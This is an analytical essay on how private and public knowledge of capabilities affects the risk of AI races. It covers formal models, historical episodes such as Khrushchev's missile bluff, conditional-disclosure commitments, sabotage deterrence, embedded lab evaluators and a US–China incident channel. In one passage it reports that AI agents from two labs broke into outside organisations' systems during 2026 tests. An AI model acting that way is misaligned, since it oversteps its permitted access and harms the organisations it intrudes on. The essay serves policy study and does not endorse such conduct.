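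A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 4, the largest possible skill gap between teams is four times the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

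Suppose two teams each know only their own capability, x. Each team's best safety level is then x ÷ (1 + e), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting its rival to cut corners and overtake it. The leader's safety level is then the gap in capability divided by e. With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, that level is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

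The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

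When skill matters a lot, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close in capability. As skill matters more (a higher µ), both situations become rarer, but the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster.

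The result reverses when enmity and µ are both low. At e = 0.5, public capabilities are safer until µ reaches about 1.67. Lower enmity helps more when capabilities are public, because halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level in that case but raises a team's safety level by only a third when knowledge is private.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but it would be hard to bring about. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own systems constantly, so the condition of private knowledge describes them better. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, an effect their model leaves out.

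### When the stronger side may lose

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability:

exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a lead affects who wins. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 88 per cent if m is 10.

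With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. A lower m means luck matters more, so two well-matched states gain less by cutting corners. If they can see each other's strength, both quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only its own weakness changes its behaviour more slowly.

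Nobody has a good way to measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low early in research and rises once developers know what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have made very little difference. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. If AI developers now believe that more computing power reliably produces better models, they probably see their own race as decisive, and we can infer from the model that openness between close rivals would then be riskier. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could also make a race more dangerous.

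The danger also rises if the loser's accidents count as well as the winner's, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. AI fits this version better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that agents from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, well before any developer had won the race.

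A wide gap between rivals isn't always reassuring either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Proof of a large lead might therefore make a mildly hostile rival more cautious but a very hostile one more reckless.

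A developer's belief about its position can matter as much as its actual position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simple game became more willing to develop unsafely when they fell behind or after their opponent had developed unsafely. The game's simplicity makes the result weak evidence of how a laboratory would behave. But if the result holds, a developer that wrongly believes its rival is ahead would take the same risks as one that is behind.

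### The missile bluff and the German bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical case of such a mistake. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet government hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and stop competing. Instead, the US Air Force believed much of it and estimated privately that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the Americans built faster. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

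The American atomic bomb project began with a similar mistake about Germany. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support such research, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost, so better information might not have stopped it.

Openness could also start a race. The Soviet Union openly launched its first satellite in October 1957. The American government, which had given its own satellite a low priority, launched one less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons secretly without provoking a race. Their table of cases lists South Africa as a close competitor, which seems wrong, because it was never near the superpowers in nuclear arms. The missile case supports their argument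 better, though the Americans had other reasons to build missiles.

All these models assume that winning is worth a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, the best way to reduce the danger may be to correct beliefs about how much winning is worth, whatever rivals know about each other.

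### "I reveal if you reveal"

The case for disclosure begins with Fearon's argument that private information can lead to war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme on avoiding conflict between powerful AI systems, drawing on game theory and international relations. One of its questions is how far cooperation breaks down as agents become less able to observe each other.

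In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) later gave a mathematical answer to part of the problem. They think computer systems could be much better than people at showing others how they work and at making promises with complicated conditions.

Their example has two countries disputing some territory. Suppose it is worth 100 and fighting would cost each country 10. The first country does not know whether the second has a strong army, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, or a weak one, with a 30 per cent chance. A strong second country expects 60 from war and a weak one expects 20. If the first country thinks the other is probably weak, it offers 20. If the other is actually strong, it refuses and they fight, which leaves the first country with only 20. Had it known the truth, it could have offered 60 and kept 40. (These numbers are invented,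 but the example works the same way with others.)

The second country could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the first country would gain 15 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 20 from an attack on the wrong one. It would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it would attack only after an inspection. If the second country would lose 25 from that attack, letting in the inspectors would leave it with 35 instead of the 60 it expects from war. It therefore refuses, and the two countries fight a war they could have avoided.

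A conditional promise removes this obstacle:

1. Each side writes a rule for its own behaviour, which can read the other side's rule.
2. Both rules name the same settlement. Here, the second country gets 60 and the first leaves the weak point alone.
3. Each rule checks whether the other would also disclose its secrets and keep to the settlement.
4. If so, both disclose and carry it out. If not, the rule reveals nothing to the other side and punishes it.

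The second country now reveals its weak point only to an opponent that has already bound itself not to attack there. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such rules can sustain any possible settlement that leaves each side at least as well off as it could be while the other was punishing it. The punishing side must keep its secrets, because punishment may work only while the cheater is uncertain.

Two computer programs that check each other could go on checking forever. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton have each program occasionally cooperate without checking, using shared random signals so that all the programs do so together. A cheat can gain from this, but if the programs skip the check 1 per cent of the time, its average gain is at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

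### What disclosure would require

For this to work, each side has to prove that the rule it shows will control its actions. It also has to be unable to change the rule after learning the other side's secrets. Each side needs a way to verify what the other discloses, and the two have to agree on a settlement when several might seem fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present institutions nor AI systems can do all this. They offer the result as an ideal to work towards.

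Sharing a program may also give away the secrets inside it before the other side has shared anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the decision-making code from private information, or putting copies of both AI systems in a secure box. The copies could read each other's rules but report only what those rules allowed. If either copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both sides would still have to trust the box, and the side that built it would have an obvious opportunity to cheat.

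Modern AI makes the problem harder because a neural network's commitments are not written as readable lines of code. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that methods requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which concerns conflict between people and AI, Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. A developer that disclosed everything it knew might therefore still mislead its rival unintentionally.

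Some sides would refuse disclosure even if the technology worked, because they would lose an advantage by correcting a rival's mistake. The Allies unknowingly had such an advantage in 1943, if fear of their imaginary nerve agents helped restrain Germany. In an exchange of secrets, they would have learned about tabun, but Germany would have learned that the Allies had nothing comparable. The Allies might still have benefited, since a warning would have let them prepare a treatment. But neither side had any reason to trust the other's promises.

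*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more practical bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Both sides would need to know roughly how wide the gap was to tell whether such a bargain was possible.

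### Can states deter each other by sabotage?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state bids for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bombing data centres. Each state should therefore expect such a bid to fail, and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

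The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because sabotage requires more information than retaliation. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, when there is little doubt that one has happened. A saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, so it needs to know how far the rival has got. It may attack a harmless project if it overestimates the rival's progress, as German experts overestimated the Allies', and it will act too late if it underestimates that progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model of preventive war by Bas and Coe, in which the estimated time until a country finishes its weapon predicts war against it better than the mere fact that it is building one.

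David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argued that states might not see the threat in time, that the line states must not cross was unclear, and that sabotage might not work. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that states can learn enough by spying, because a bid for dominance would involve many people and a great deal of computing power. Their reply is more convincing about a project's size than about its progress, which observers cannot see from outside a data centre.

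Inspections could make sabotage based on a mistake less likely. But they could also show a rival where an attack would do the most damage, like the weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example. A state that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hide the evidence that might prevent it. This connection between the two proposals is an inference.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Agreements to slow down also depend on seeing what a rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree on a common pace but whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. The longer a capability stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement.

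In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working there. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, communications with lawyers or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove passages in a few categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

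These terms followed a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working in two laboratories at once.

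Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also keep any one evaluator from comparing two rivals, which an agreement between laboratories might require. An evaluator with access to both could confirm that each had kept to a limit without telling either what the other had built, but present arrangements do not provide for this.

The system was also incomplete in October. OpenAI had not finished its contracts with assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open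 letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

Even an independent evaluator with full access cannot learn everything by testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said that it is very hard to infer much about other settings from test results. For a rival, the published reports will probably be better evidence about a laboratory's accidents and precautions than about its best model.

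### The US–China incident channel

Governments have started with accidents too. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a separate channel for AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date and, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), left open which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

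In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

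In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

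A channel like this could keep a country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it would not show either country how strong the other's models are. Germany reportedly came close to acting on such a mistake after the Kassel firestorm in 1943. A prompt message would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had attacked would also call the attack an accident. Evidence that the other side could check, such as an agent's logs, would be more convincing. But sharing logs would also reveal what the agent can do, which gives a government a reason to report less than it knows. Neither Triolo nor the governments have made this comparison with 1943.

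### What carries over from 1943

The German case is relevant to AI only for what it shows about information. It is not evidence of how dangerous AI is or how an AI system would behave in a war.

If doubt can deter, a side with no hidden strength gains by hinting that it has some, as Baliga and Sjöström argue for weapons in their model of deterrence by doubt. One can infer that AI developers and governments would do the same, and that such hints would multiply as each side answered the other's. People would then give less weight to every hint, including the true ones, just as British specialists dismissed the captured chemist who described tabun. Some rivals might also take offence. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one culture considers acceptable ambiguity can look like deception to another.

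Someone who reports evidence to a leader can change the leader's estimate, as Ambros may have done in May 1943. An AI model that summarises intelligence could do the same. This too is an inference, slightly supported by Payne's simulated crises, in which GPT-5.2 may have taken its view of its opponent from its briefing. If rival governments relied on the same model, they might also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas in 1943 German and Allied experts made opposite mistakes. A leader could reduce the risk by asking for the evidence separately from the conclusion, and for reasons the conclusion might be wrong.

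The greatest difference between nerve agents and AI models is that models are easy to copy. Germany needed years to turn tabun into a weapon it could manufacture, but a thief who steals a trained model needs only enough computing power to run it. A lead based on a secret model could therefore vanish much sooner than Germany's lead in nerve agents would have, even after a successful surprise. Inspectors could test a model in days if its owner let them run it, but they could not easily show that they had seen the owner's best model or that no other copy existed. Unlike a tabun works, which was hard to duplicate, a model deleted in front of an inspector may still exist on another disk.
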